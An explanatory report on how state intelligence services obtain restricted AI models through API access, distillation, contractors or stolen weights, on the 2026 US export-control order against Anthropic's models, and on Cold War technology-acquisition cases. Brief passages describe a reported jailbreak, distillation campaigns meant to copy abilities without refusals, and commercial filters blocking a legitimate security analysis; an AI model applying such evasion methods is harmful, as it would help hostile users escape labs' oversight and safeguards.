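# How state intelligence services obtain restricted AI models, and whether AI companies would detect and disclose it

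## What it means for an intelligence service to obtain a restricted AI model

Two unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* said the US National Security Agency (NSA) was using an AI model called Mythos Preview in spring 2026. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect government networks. The model's developer, the US company Anthropic, considered its hacking abilities too dangerous for general release and had given access to only about 40 organisations. Anthropic had named 12 of them, and one source said the NSA was among the others. At the time, the Department of Defense, which oversees the NSA, was calling Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and trying to cut it off.

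Anthropic evidently knew about this customer, and the public found out through a leak. The case raises the questions of how outsiders can tell that an intelligence service has such a model, and whether the company would know, and say so, if the service had used another name.

An intelligence service is a civilian or military state body that collects secret information or runs covert operations. A lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that develops frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A restricted model is one that some users are barred from using by the lab's terms, a limited release or the law. Mythos Preview, for example, had a limited release. Anthropic's terms bar commercial access to its Claude models in China and by Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).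 In June 2026, the US government used export-control law to bar all foreign nationals from two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Use, outputs and weights

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which specialised chips use to compute each answer. Customers almost never receive that file. Instead, they get access through an API (application programming interface). Their software sends a request over the internet, the model runs on servers belonging to the lab or a cloud provider, and only the answer comes back. An intelligence service with API access can do what any other customer can, such as write code, translate and sort documents, or set the model to work through a long task by itself. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude in a spying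 operation against computer networks, which Anthropic detected in September 2025.

With API access, the lab can cut the user off. It can also cut off everyone, as Anthropic did when it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers after the June 2026 order, according to Defense One's *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* (2026). The lab's safeguards also stay in force, and they sometimes block legitimate users. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, tried to analyse the traces of a break-in with commercial models, the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The requests also pass through machines on which the lab or its cloud partner can keep logs. Logging is probably the most serious drawback for an intelligence service, because its questions to the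 model show what it is working on.

A user who expects to lose access to a model may try to reproduce some of its abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Labs commonly use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own products. A distiller violating a lab's terms may use hundreds of API accounts to send tens of thousands of variations on a prompt, all aimed at one skill such as programming, and then train its own model to imitate the answers. In some of the traffic that Anthropic traced, Claude graded answers against a rubric so that the grades could be used to train another model. The result is a separate model with its own weights, which can come close to the original in the targeted skills but may be much worse at everything else.

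A lab can stop the collection by banning the accounts, but it cannot recall answers the distiller has already saved, and its logs do not cover what the distiller does with them afterwards. Anthropic thinks models copied in this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It gives no test results to support this judgement and has a commercial interest in it. However, a distiller chooses which skills to copy and has little reason to copy the model's refusals.

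Whoever holds the weights needs no further dealings with the lab. They can run the model on machines with no internet connection and train it further, including to stop it refusing requests. Any filters the lab ran alongside the model stay on the lab's servers, and the lab has no account to ban or requests to log. Hugging Face's experience is a harmless example. After the commercial providers blocked its staff, they switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights), ran it on the company's own infrastructure, and finished the analysis without any of the attacker's data leaving the company.

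Stolen weights are less valuable than this may suggest, because they are a fixed copy of a model that the lab keeps improving, and running them takes chips. A New York Times article, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), reported that in May 2026 a shortage of Nvidia's newest chips was keeping the CIA and NSA from running the latest versions of ChatGPT on their classified systems, and that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request to catch up. A poorer service with stolen weights could well have more trouble, although some models, such as Mythos, also run on the previous generation of chips. Dave Banerjee's blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* argues that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling a stolen model to the public, because it lacks the chips to compete on price. If so, a state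 would more likely keep the model for its own use, which outsiders would be much less likely to notice.

### How the model reaches its user

How much a lab can see also depends on the channel. It sees the most when a customer signs up with it directly, because it then has the customer's account, payment method, network addresses and requests. Anthropic used network addresses and request metadata (the technical details attached to each request) to trace distillation campaigns to particular Chinese companies, and it noticed that some of the accounts shared payment methods.

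Customers can also rent many of the same models from a cloud provider. The provider signs up the customer and takes the payment, so the lab probably has to ask the provider who the customer is. How much of the traffic the lab can read depends on the terms between the two companies. Proxy services, which are resellers that pass their customers' requests through accounts that are not theirs, take advantage of this split in information. Those that Anthropic described spread their traffic across its own API and several clouds at once. Anthropic says it now shares technical indicators with cloud providers, presumably because neither side can see all of such a network from its own records.

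Some agencies get a model inside a contractor's product. Claude reached US defence and intelligence agencies for classified work through a partnership with the data-analysis company Palantir, according to the technology site Built In. The lab's direct customer may then be the contractor, and the lab may know only what the contractor tells it about the final user. The agency may not know exactly which of its software contains the model. In July 2026 the Air Force wrote to its big contractors, telling them to remove Anthropic's products from their code in its weapons and control software, then suspended the instruction within a month, according to a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026).

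A government can also run the model on its own network. Until early 2026 Anthropic provided the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). US classified networks never connect to the public internet, and the intelligence agencies run their models there mainly in separate data centres operated by Amazon. The lab knows that the government has the model because it supplied it, but it cannot watch the requests from its own offices. It depends on whatever reporting the contract provides for and on any staff it has on site. Paganini's *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (2026) cites a June 2026 Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. The lab also has less power to cut off access. By August 2026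 Pentagon officials said they had replaced Claude in nearly all of the military systems that once used it, and that the Pentagon had done the removal itself, system by system. This arrangement lies between API access and possession of the weights, because a copy runs on machines that the government guards, under a contract that limits what the government may do with it.

### Hostile, allied and home services

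Intelligence services that might want a restricted model fall into three kinds, depending on their relation to the lab's country. The NSA, for example, is a home service for Anthropic but would be a foreign one for the Chinese lab DeepSeek.

The lab's terms or the law bar a hostile foreign service from access, so it has to pose as someone else. The Chinese group of September 2025 is the clearest example. A later one comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. As the trade publication CyberScoop noted, these included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. Labels like "state-sponsored" and "Russian-aligned" don't specify whether the operators were officers of a service, hired contractors or sympathisers.

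Distillation by companies in a hostile state is a separate case. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies that had distilled American models, likely with the Chinese government's awareness, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Anthropic has warned that foreign labs can feed what they extract into military and intelligence systems. This may well happen, but neither the government's likely awareness nor Anthropic's warning shows that a Chinese intelligence service has obtained a model this way.

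An allied service can usually ask for access, and may get it through another body. The NSA's British counterparts have said they can use Mythos through the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. But allies are still legally foreign. The US order of June 2026 covered every foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic, and the government lifted it two weeks later without a public explanation.

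The home service has the most ways to obtain a restricted model. It can sign a contract, call on the rest of the government for support, and in some circumstances legally compel a lab to cooperate or stay silent. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* quotes an administration official as saying, "All the intel agencies use Anthropic." But a home service can also lose access because of its own government. The Pentagon's blacklisting shut Anthropic out of military contracts, and a federal appeals court upheld it in September 2026, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The White House had by then authorised the NSA to keep using an Anthropic model. Then in June, parts of the agency lost the newer Mythos 5 when the White House imposed limits, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos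 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). Because one part of the government forbade what another allowed, calling a model "restricted" means little without specifying the rule and the date.

### Why a service might avoid a formal agreement

A formal agreement is a contract, licence or published arrangement under which the lab knowingly serves a named government body for a stated use. A classified contract counts even if outsiders cannot read it, such as the one Anthropic and the US government were finalising in May 2026 for the NSA's access. The preceding weeks are harder to classify, because Anthropic knew who its customer was but no signed contract had become public. An agreement with one government body does not cover related bodies. OpenAI had a contract with the Pentagon in May 2026, but the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, still needed a separate one.

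A hostile intelligence service goes without an agreement simply because it can't get one. A service that could get one might still avoid it to hide its interest in the model. If it only wants to keep that interest out of the news, it can sign an agreement and ask the lab for discretion. Anthropic, for example, kept most of its Mythos customers' names private. The service has to avoid an agreement only if it wants to hide its interest from the lab or the lab's government.

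A service may also want a model for uses that the lab prohibits. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use". But officials said the spy agencies were comfortable with the limits on surveillance, because the law already restricts how the NSA and CIA may collect information on Americans. For a US service, avoiding a lab's limits on surveillance therefore seems a weaker motive than the public dispute suggests.

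The table shows what a service might obtain and who obtains it. "No public case" leaves open the possibility that a case went undetected or undisclosed, especially for weights, because a thief who runs a stolen copy sends the lab nothing it could log. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood listed old-fashioned espionage among the methods China uses to take American AI technology. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier lab's weights.

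| | Hostile service | Allied service | Home service |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude, 2025 (Anthropic) | British services using Mythos through the AI Security Institute; technical channel not public (Axios) | NSA using Mythos Preview; technical channel not public (Axios) |
| Outputs for distillation | No public case of a service; six Chinese companies, likely with government awareness (Defense One) | No public case | No public case |
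| Weights | No public case | No public case | No public case of possession outside a contract; Anthropic supplied a model for the Pentagon's classified cloud (Bloomberg Government) |

An investigator judging a suspected case first has to establish which rule barred this user from the model at the time. Past cases of states obtaining other restricted technology can then help the investigator anticipate the methods. The next step is to consider the possible routes. A state might use resellers or front companies (firms that look independent but buy for a concealed party). It might also go through vendors or staff, exploit weak security around the model's weights, or use access that home and allied governments can arrange. If one of these routes fits, the investigator still has to find the user among the lab's ordinary customers and decide, with a stated confidence, which state is responsible.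 The remaining questions are what the lab must report, what the law forbids it to say, and how far to trust its statements or its silence.

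## Establishing which rule the access broke

An employee of Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary can lawfully use an OpenAI model, but using an Anthropic model would break that company's ban on Chinese-owned customers. If the user were really a Russian military intelligence officer, an American company that knowingly served them would probably be breaking the law. The rules can also change within weeks. The US government imposed a sweeping one on 12 June 2026 and withdrew it on 30 June.

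### Contracts and laws

Labs decide in their terms of service which countries they will sell to, and some also exclude customers based on who owns them. In September 2025 Anthropic barred any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in a country it doesn't serve, such as China. A customer who evades these terms has broken a contract. The lab can close the account and perhaps sue, but the customer hasn't committed a crime unless they also broke a criminal law, for example by paying with stolen cards.

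A limited release adds a list of approved customers. Anthropic drew up its own list for Mythos Preview, so a listed company that lent its login to an outsider would breach its agreement with Anthropic. In late June 2026, at the government's request, OpenAI offered its new models first to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary way for labs to work with the government before a release, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government's request therefore did not give OpenAI's list the force of law.

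Export controls are law, and wilful violations are crimes. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which can require a licence depending on what an item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what.

Sanctions administered by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control forbid dealings with listed people and organisations. Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, and its security service, the FSB, have been on the US list since 2016. Sanctions also cover services more easily than export controls do. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that the sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. However, the statute behind most sanctions exempts "informational materials", and a lab could argue that a model's answers qualify.

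### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its more restricted Mythos model, on 9 June 2026. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested the model beforehand and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald, 2026). A researcher at Amazon then reportedly found a jailbreak (a way past the model's safeguards), and Amazon's chief executive raised the matter with the administration.

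On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national anywhere, with the threat of "prompt criminal and civil penalties". This was an is-informed letter, which notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a given export. Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips to particular Chinese buyers. It does not make them public, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), so other labs could have received one without outsiders knowing.

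Anthropic disabled both models for everyone within hours because it had no way to block only the people the letter covered. Its sign-up process did not ask for nationality, and a commercial VPN can disguise a user's location. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* also pointed out that geofencing cannot exclude a foreign-born engineer in a San Francisco office.

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. He did not write that any of them had done so, so the letter is not evidence that they had. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details. The company believed the jailbreak had prompted the letter, and said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known software flaws that other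 public models could also find. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the same jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 only for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed restricted. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new BIS evaluation of the "diversion risks". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that Anthropic would restore Fable 5 with extra filters against hacking tasks. The company also promised to give the government access to models before release and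 information about jailbreaks and misuse.

| Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | No licence needed; Anthropic's terms applied | No licence needed; Anthropic chose the customers |
| 12 to 26 June | Licence needed for any foreign national | Licence needed for any foreign national |
| 26 to 30 June | Licence needed for any foreign national | No licence needed for listed organisations and their foreign staff, or for Anthropic's |
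| After 30 June | No licence needed under the letter | No licence needed under the letter |

The table shows few ways the access could have breached this order. Ordinary customers could not reach either model during the full restriction, and the letter did not apply before or after it. The remaining possibilities are that foreign staff inside Anthropic used a model without a licence, or that a listed organisation passed Mythos 5 to an unlisted foreigner in the last days of June.

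### The order's two legal grounds

Lutnick's first ground was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The same section sets out a process of interagency review and public notice. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four House members asked whether Commerce had followed this process. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that is-informed letters did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). That may be right about is-informed letters in general, but it doesn't obviously answer the members' question, which was about identifying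 a new technology to control.

The second ground, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end user" in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities provided some factual basis for concluding that such a risk exists, but it found no precedent for applying a country-specific rule to every foreign person.

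In an ordinary case, this second rule matters more than the first. It covers the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of armed forces, which include the GRU but not a civilian service such as China's Ministry of State Security. A related rule, § 744.6, forbids Americans and American companies to knowingly support the same military users without a licence, and support can include performing a service. A lab that discovers the GRU behind an account and leaves it open could therefore break § 744.6 even if API access is not an export, but a lab that the GRU has deceived lacks the knowledge the rule requires.

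### Whether API access is an export

Sending a controlled item abroad is an export. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export", which counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The June letter relied on both definitions, so its legality depends on whether someone who types a question and reads the answer has received the model or the technology in it.

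The Harvard Law Review essay argues that users of a model have not received a release of its technology, because they never see the weights, the architecture or the source code. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not one either, because neither reveals the underlying technology.

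BIS's record on cloud computing supports the same conclusion. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of hosted software is not an export. According to the law firm Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), this applies only if the foreign user cannot download the software and does not receive code, a licence key or controlled technology. An API customer fits that description closely. Congress also seems to have thought that BIS lacked the power to control remote access. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to it. An earlier version had stalled in the Senate, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and the new one was still pending when the June order came out. The bill is only modest evidence of what existing law means, because legislators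 sometimes pass bills to remove doubt.

The essay also compares giving someone access to a model with sharing object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Showing a foreign colleague source code, the version that programmers write, can be a deemed export. The regulations expressly exclude object code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source from it. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise shouldn't make model access a release. The analogy works well for foreign nationals inside the United States but is weaker for a user in Shanghai, because sending object code out of the country has long counted as an export.

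Commerce could reply that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to release, and Anthropic's own warnings about Chinese labs suggest that the risk is real. But distillation doesn't give anyone Anthropic's weights. The argument also applies only to customers who collect answers on a large scale, so it might justify cutting off a network of hundreds of accounts but hardly a Canadian who asks one question.

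*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) raises another possibility, that some individual answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If a model explains to a foreign user how to build such a tool, the user has plainly received the explanation, so there is no doubt that it was released. The theory fails as a defence of the June order, because the letter restricted the models themselves and named no controlled item that their answers would help anyone build. It seems much stronger when an investigator has the logs and can point to a particular answer.

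*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless 2026) sets out the argument in the government's favor that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that officials who fear a dangerous leak should stop it first and settle the technical arguments later. That explains why the government would want the power, but not how a typed answer releases the model. Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face, though he too thought it far from clear that remote use is an export. He thought export controls fit the model's weights best.

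The critics have the better case against a blanket ban on access under the text of the regulations, but a transfer of the weights would probably count as a release. No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its law firm, Spencer Fane. BIS has not given up its claim, and Kessler told the House committee that companies now know it has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

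### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS's interim final rule of 19 November 2026 is about renting chips, so it does not settle which rule the access broke. It requires a licence to export or transfer advanced AI chips if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence.

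The rule requires data centres and chip exporters to check for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the countries concerned, in wording quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). It therefore still applies to a Chinese company that rents chips through a subsidiary with a Singapore address.

Buying answers from a model that a lab runs on servers in the United States probably doesn't break the rule, because the lab has exported no chips. BIS (2026) described the rule as addressing remote access to "chips and servers", and its main provisions do not make the use of a model a licensable export. The rule also deletes the control-list entry for model weights, which the Biden administration created in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce. Wiley's lawyers concluded that the rule narrows BIS's older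 position on hosted services without overturning it. The rule might arguably cover a very large API customer served from a data centre abroad, since running a model for a customer also uses computing power on their behalf.

### Lawful sales to Chinese-owned companies

In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed that they supplied AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026), which cites a Financial Times investigation, notes that all three parent companies were on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of companies it accuses of ties to the Chinese military.

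The sales were lawful because that list restricts the Pentagon's contracting and does not forbid American companies to sell to the firms on it. Export controls did not prohibit the sales either, given BIS's long-held view of hosted software. The June letter had gone to Anthropic alone, and Lutnick had already withdrawn it. The customers were also in Singapore, where both labs do business. The November rule would now cover these subsidiaries if they rented enough chips, but it does not appear to stop them from buying a model's answers. None of this shows that a Chinese intelligence service used the models, but it does mean that a customer's Chinese parent company is not, by itself, evidence of illegal access.

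### Distillation

Distillation usually breaks a lab's terms, whoever does it, but whether it breaks federal law is less clear. The White House took steps against it in April 2026, and Senators Bill Hagerty and Andy Kim have proposed a bill that has not yet become law. Until it does, a case against a distiller is stronger if it rests on breach of contract, or on any fraud used to open the accounts, than if it rests on the theory that access is an export.

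### Deciding which rule applies

1. Who was the user? If it was a sanctioned body such as the GRU or FSB, start with sanctions. For military intelligence in a country that § 744.22 names, check that rule and § 744.6 as well, and find out when the lab knew. An allied service is still a foreign person under export control, whereas a US agency is not.
2. Where is it owned? Trace the ultimate parent and compare it with the lab's terms on the date of use. The same subsidiary may be a legitimate customer of one lab and a forbidden customer of another.
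3. What did it receive? Stolen weights point to the Economic Espionage Act, which covers the theft of trade secrets for a foreign government, and to export control. Rented chips point to the November rule. With ordinary answers, look for any that contained controlled technology, and for collection on a scale that suggests distillation.
4. Which rule then applied? Check for a limited-release list or an is-informed letter in force on that day. If the user broke only the lab's terms, the matter is a breach of contract. If it broke no term and no law, the access was lawful, even if the user was an intelligence service.

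## How states obtained restricted commercial technology before AI

The Soviet Union tried to get Western technology through open, legal channels before it turned to its spies. Its State Committee for Science and Technology arranged scientific exchanges and decided how to spend scarce foreign currency on lawful purchases. If these did not produce the item, the committee asked the intelligence services to get it secretly, according to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982). A buyer that had once dealt openly could therefore return later under a false name.

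### The Soviet shopping list

The fullest public account of this system is *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), a white paper from the Office of the Secretary of Defense that relies heavily on the Soviets' own figures. It names no author, but the CIA's deputy director for intelligence remarked in a covering note, the *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, that the graphics and style might look familiar, which suggests that the CIA wrote it.

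Soviet designers in 12 defence industries asked for particular Western products or documents. The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) turned these requests into a list of "requirements" and assigned them to the KGB, the GRU, several trade and science bodies, and the East European intelligence services, with a budget of about half a billion roubles a year. Some requirements named the firm or even the person who had the item. For one item, an American MK 46 torpedo, the VPK allotted more than 1.25 million roubles. In the early 1980s the electronics ministry asked for a Fairchild machine that tested memory chips. The job went to the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the KGB, and Soviet engineers eventually copied the machine's design.

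In the five years to 1980, Soviet collectors obtained more than 30,000 pieces of equipment and 400,000 technical documents, and fully met about 3,500 requirements. Roughly 90 per cent of the documents that arrived each year were unclassified, and NASA's documents and contractor studies were the most important open source on aerospace. The KGB, the GRU and their East European partners satisfied 60 to 70 per cent of all the requirements met, but about 90 per cent of those that Soviet officials judged most significant.

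How often the system succeeded is less certain. According to the white paper, collectors met about a third of the requirements each year, in whole or in part. In *Duping the Soviets* (1996), Gus Weiss gives a figure of two-thirds to three-quarters for Line X, the KGB's arm for collecting technology. Weiss worked on the National Security Council staff and had read the KGB documents. The two figures may be compatible, because unmet requirements stayed on the list. If collectors met a third of the outstanding items every year, they would have met about 70 per cent of any one year's list after three years (1 − (2/3)³). So Western controls obstructed collectors, but a patient state could still get most of what it wanted.

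The KGB set up Line X and its parent directorate in 1970, and Western governments had no firm evidence of the programme for about 11 years, though there were hints. Known or suspected intelligence officers made up about a third of a 100-member Soviet agricultural delegation to the United States, and a visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. The Commerce Department once discovered that Line X was trying to get an embargoed computer through a dummy company created for that deal. Officials intercepted the container and filled it with sandbags. Weiss and a few colleagues argued that such incidents belonged to one campaign, but the officials who set intelligence priorities replied that there was "no evidence" of it.

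The evidence came from a KGB engineer, Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, whom French intelligence code-named Farewell. He supplied 4,000 KGB documents, and in July 1981 President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him. The documents named more than 200 Line X officers and gave over 100 leads to people they had recruited. By his own account, Weiss suggested supplying Line X with products that were on its list of unmet requirements but would later fail. The CIA then supplied doctored chips and defective plans. Weiss called the scheme a great success, though he was not a neutral judge because he had proposed it.

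Some sellers knowingly broke the rules, while others did not know what was happening. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) summarises another 1982 CIA report, which described dummy Western companies, foreign purchasing agents, Soviet agents inside firms, and firms willing to break the rules for profit. A company could employ an agent for years without knowing it. William Bell, a radar specialist at Hughes Aircraft, worked for Polish intelligence for about three years, and Manfred Rotsch, a head of planning at the West German aircraft maker MBB, worked for the KGB for 17 years.

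### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group Toshiba, was one of the willing sellers. The Soviet Union had learned from a spy ring with access to US Navy secrets that American forces could track its submarines by the noise of their propellers. It wanted huge computer-controlled milling machines that could cut along nine axes at once to make quieter propellers. Cocom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls, barred sales of machines with more than two axes to the Soviet bloc.

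In 1980 Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with KGB links, approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, which used the large trading house C. Itoh as its export broker. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian company, supplied the computer controllers and software. The first four machines cost $17.4 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), and a second order for four smaller machines followed.

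The Tokyo District Court's judgment in *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988) leaves little doubt that Toshiba Machine knew it was evading export controls. The company fitted each machine with a two-axis controller so that it seemed to need no licence, and secretly designed the equipment to be converted once it reached the Soviet Union. Officials at Japan's trade ministry normally assumed that applicants told the truth, and they trusted the big trading company involved. Kongsberg also misled the Norwegian authorities, telling them that its controllers were for less capable machines. Toshiba Machine's parent company maintained that it had known nothing.

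The sale apparently stayed hidden for about four years after the 1981 contracts. According to the Japanese account that Wrubel reports, Wako Koeki's Moscow manager, Kazuo Kumagai, threatened in December 1985 to reveal it unless someone paid him. When no money came, he allegedly wrote to Cocom. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from a series of clues. King's College London says both accounts may be true. The Tokyo District Court found that Kumagai had disclosed the sale to Cocom, and that the people involved then agreed to destroy documents and file a false report with the ministry. Kumagai was himself involved in the sale, since parts and software for the machines had passed through him on their way to the Soviet customer in 1984.

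Japan took more than another year to admit the breach. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article by a CIA officer whose name the agency has withheld, describes the sequence. The United States first took intelligence to Tokyo in 1986, and the Japanese government denied the allegations. In December a senior Pentagon official presented better evidence, which Tokyo rejected based on information from Toshiba. The Japanese government opened its own investigation only after the American press reported the story in April 1987, and it admitted the violation by July. A government that relies on the suspected seller for its facts may receive only the seller's cover story.

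Because of the delay, Japan's three-year time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had run out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Prosecutors could therefore charge only the later supply of parts and software. The court fined the company 2 million yen and gave two of its managers suspended sentences.

### Matrix Churchill

Iraq went further and bought the manufacturer. In October 1987 TMG Engineering, which presented itself as a group of European and Middle Eastern investors, acquired a struggling toolmaker in Coventry, soon renamed Matrix Churchill. A second company, TDG, held 89 per cent of TMG, and four of the toolmaker's directors held the rest. Safa al-Habobi, the head of Iraq's secret military procurement, chaired all three companies, according to Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks' *Matrix Churchill Group*. The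 toolmaker's managers knew that Iraq was in control.

Iraq wanted computer-controlled machine tools to make shells, fuses and rocket parts. It ordered some directly from the British company Matrix Churchill and others through Cardoen, a Chilean arms company. The export licence applications stated civilian uses, and the British government approved them. In 1989 and 1990 Matrix Churchill also made more than 600 parts for the gas centrifuges Iraq hoped to use to enrich uranium.

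British intelligence learned of the military purpose almost immediately because it had informants in the company, including Mark Gutteridge, a sales executive. The Independent reported from the trial that an MI5 officer had wined and dined Gutteridge and told him the prime minister would see one of his reports. The managing director, Paul Henderson, also became an informant. Sir Richard Scott, the judge who led the official inquiry, found that intelligence reports of 30 November 1987 had given firm evidence that the tools were for munitions. An employee had also written to the Foreign Office. Ministers nevertheless approved the export of lathes knowing that Iraq would use them to make shells, according to extracts from Scott's report in Blackhurst, Cooper and Hellier (1996), *100 damning criticisms by Scott that MPs must consider today*.

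Customs, which enforced export law, was much slower. It began its enquiries in June 1990, after the West German authorities had warned it twice that Iraq was diverting the tools to military use. HM Customs & Excise's *The Prosecution of Henderson, Abraham and Allen (Matrix Churchill)* (1996) says that Henderson never told his handlers what the two contracts in the case were for. The department also conceded that its investigators had seen an intelligence report on the exports in 1989 and missed its significance. That report had been sent for routine destruction by the time they needed it.

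Customs charged Henderson and two colleagues in February 1991. The trial collapsed in November 1992, after Alan Clark, the former trade minister, accepted under cross-examination that toolmakers might have understood his advice to mean they didn't have to state the real use on their applications. According to *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, the government let the exports continue partly to protect its informants, learn more about Iraq's arms industry and keep the business from going to European competitors. A government's decision to leave a buyer alone is therefore poor evidence that it didn't know about the buyer.

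### Serniya, NSO and Trenchant

Russia's Serniya network worked much like the old Soviet system. The Moscow company Serniya Engineering and a related firm, Sertal, bought advanced electronics and test equipment under the direction of Russian intelligence, according to the US Justice Department's *Russian Military and Intelligence Agencies Procurement Network Indicted*. Prosecutors alleged that one defendant passed requests from the Russian end users to two people affiliated with the companies, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims' *International Trade Enforcement Roundup* (2022). Those two allegedly worked with Boris Livshits, who used shell companies and bank accounts in New York to route the shipments and invented business records to disguise them. If the charges are true, the network deceived its American suppliers.

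The network had operated since at least 2017, according to AFP's *US charges seven in Russian smuggling ring* (2022). The US government sanctioned it after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and announced charges against seven people that December. One of them, Vadim Konoshchenok, was a suspected FSB officer. Estonian police had arrested him a week earlier and found about 375 pounds of American-made ammunition in a warehouse he used, according to the US Justice Department's *Five Russian Nationals Including Suspected FSB Officer and Two US Nationals Charged*.

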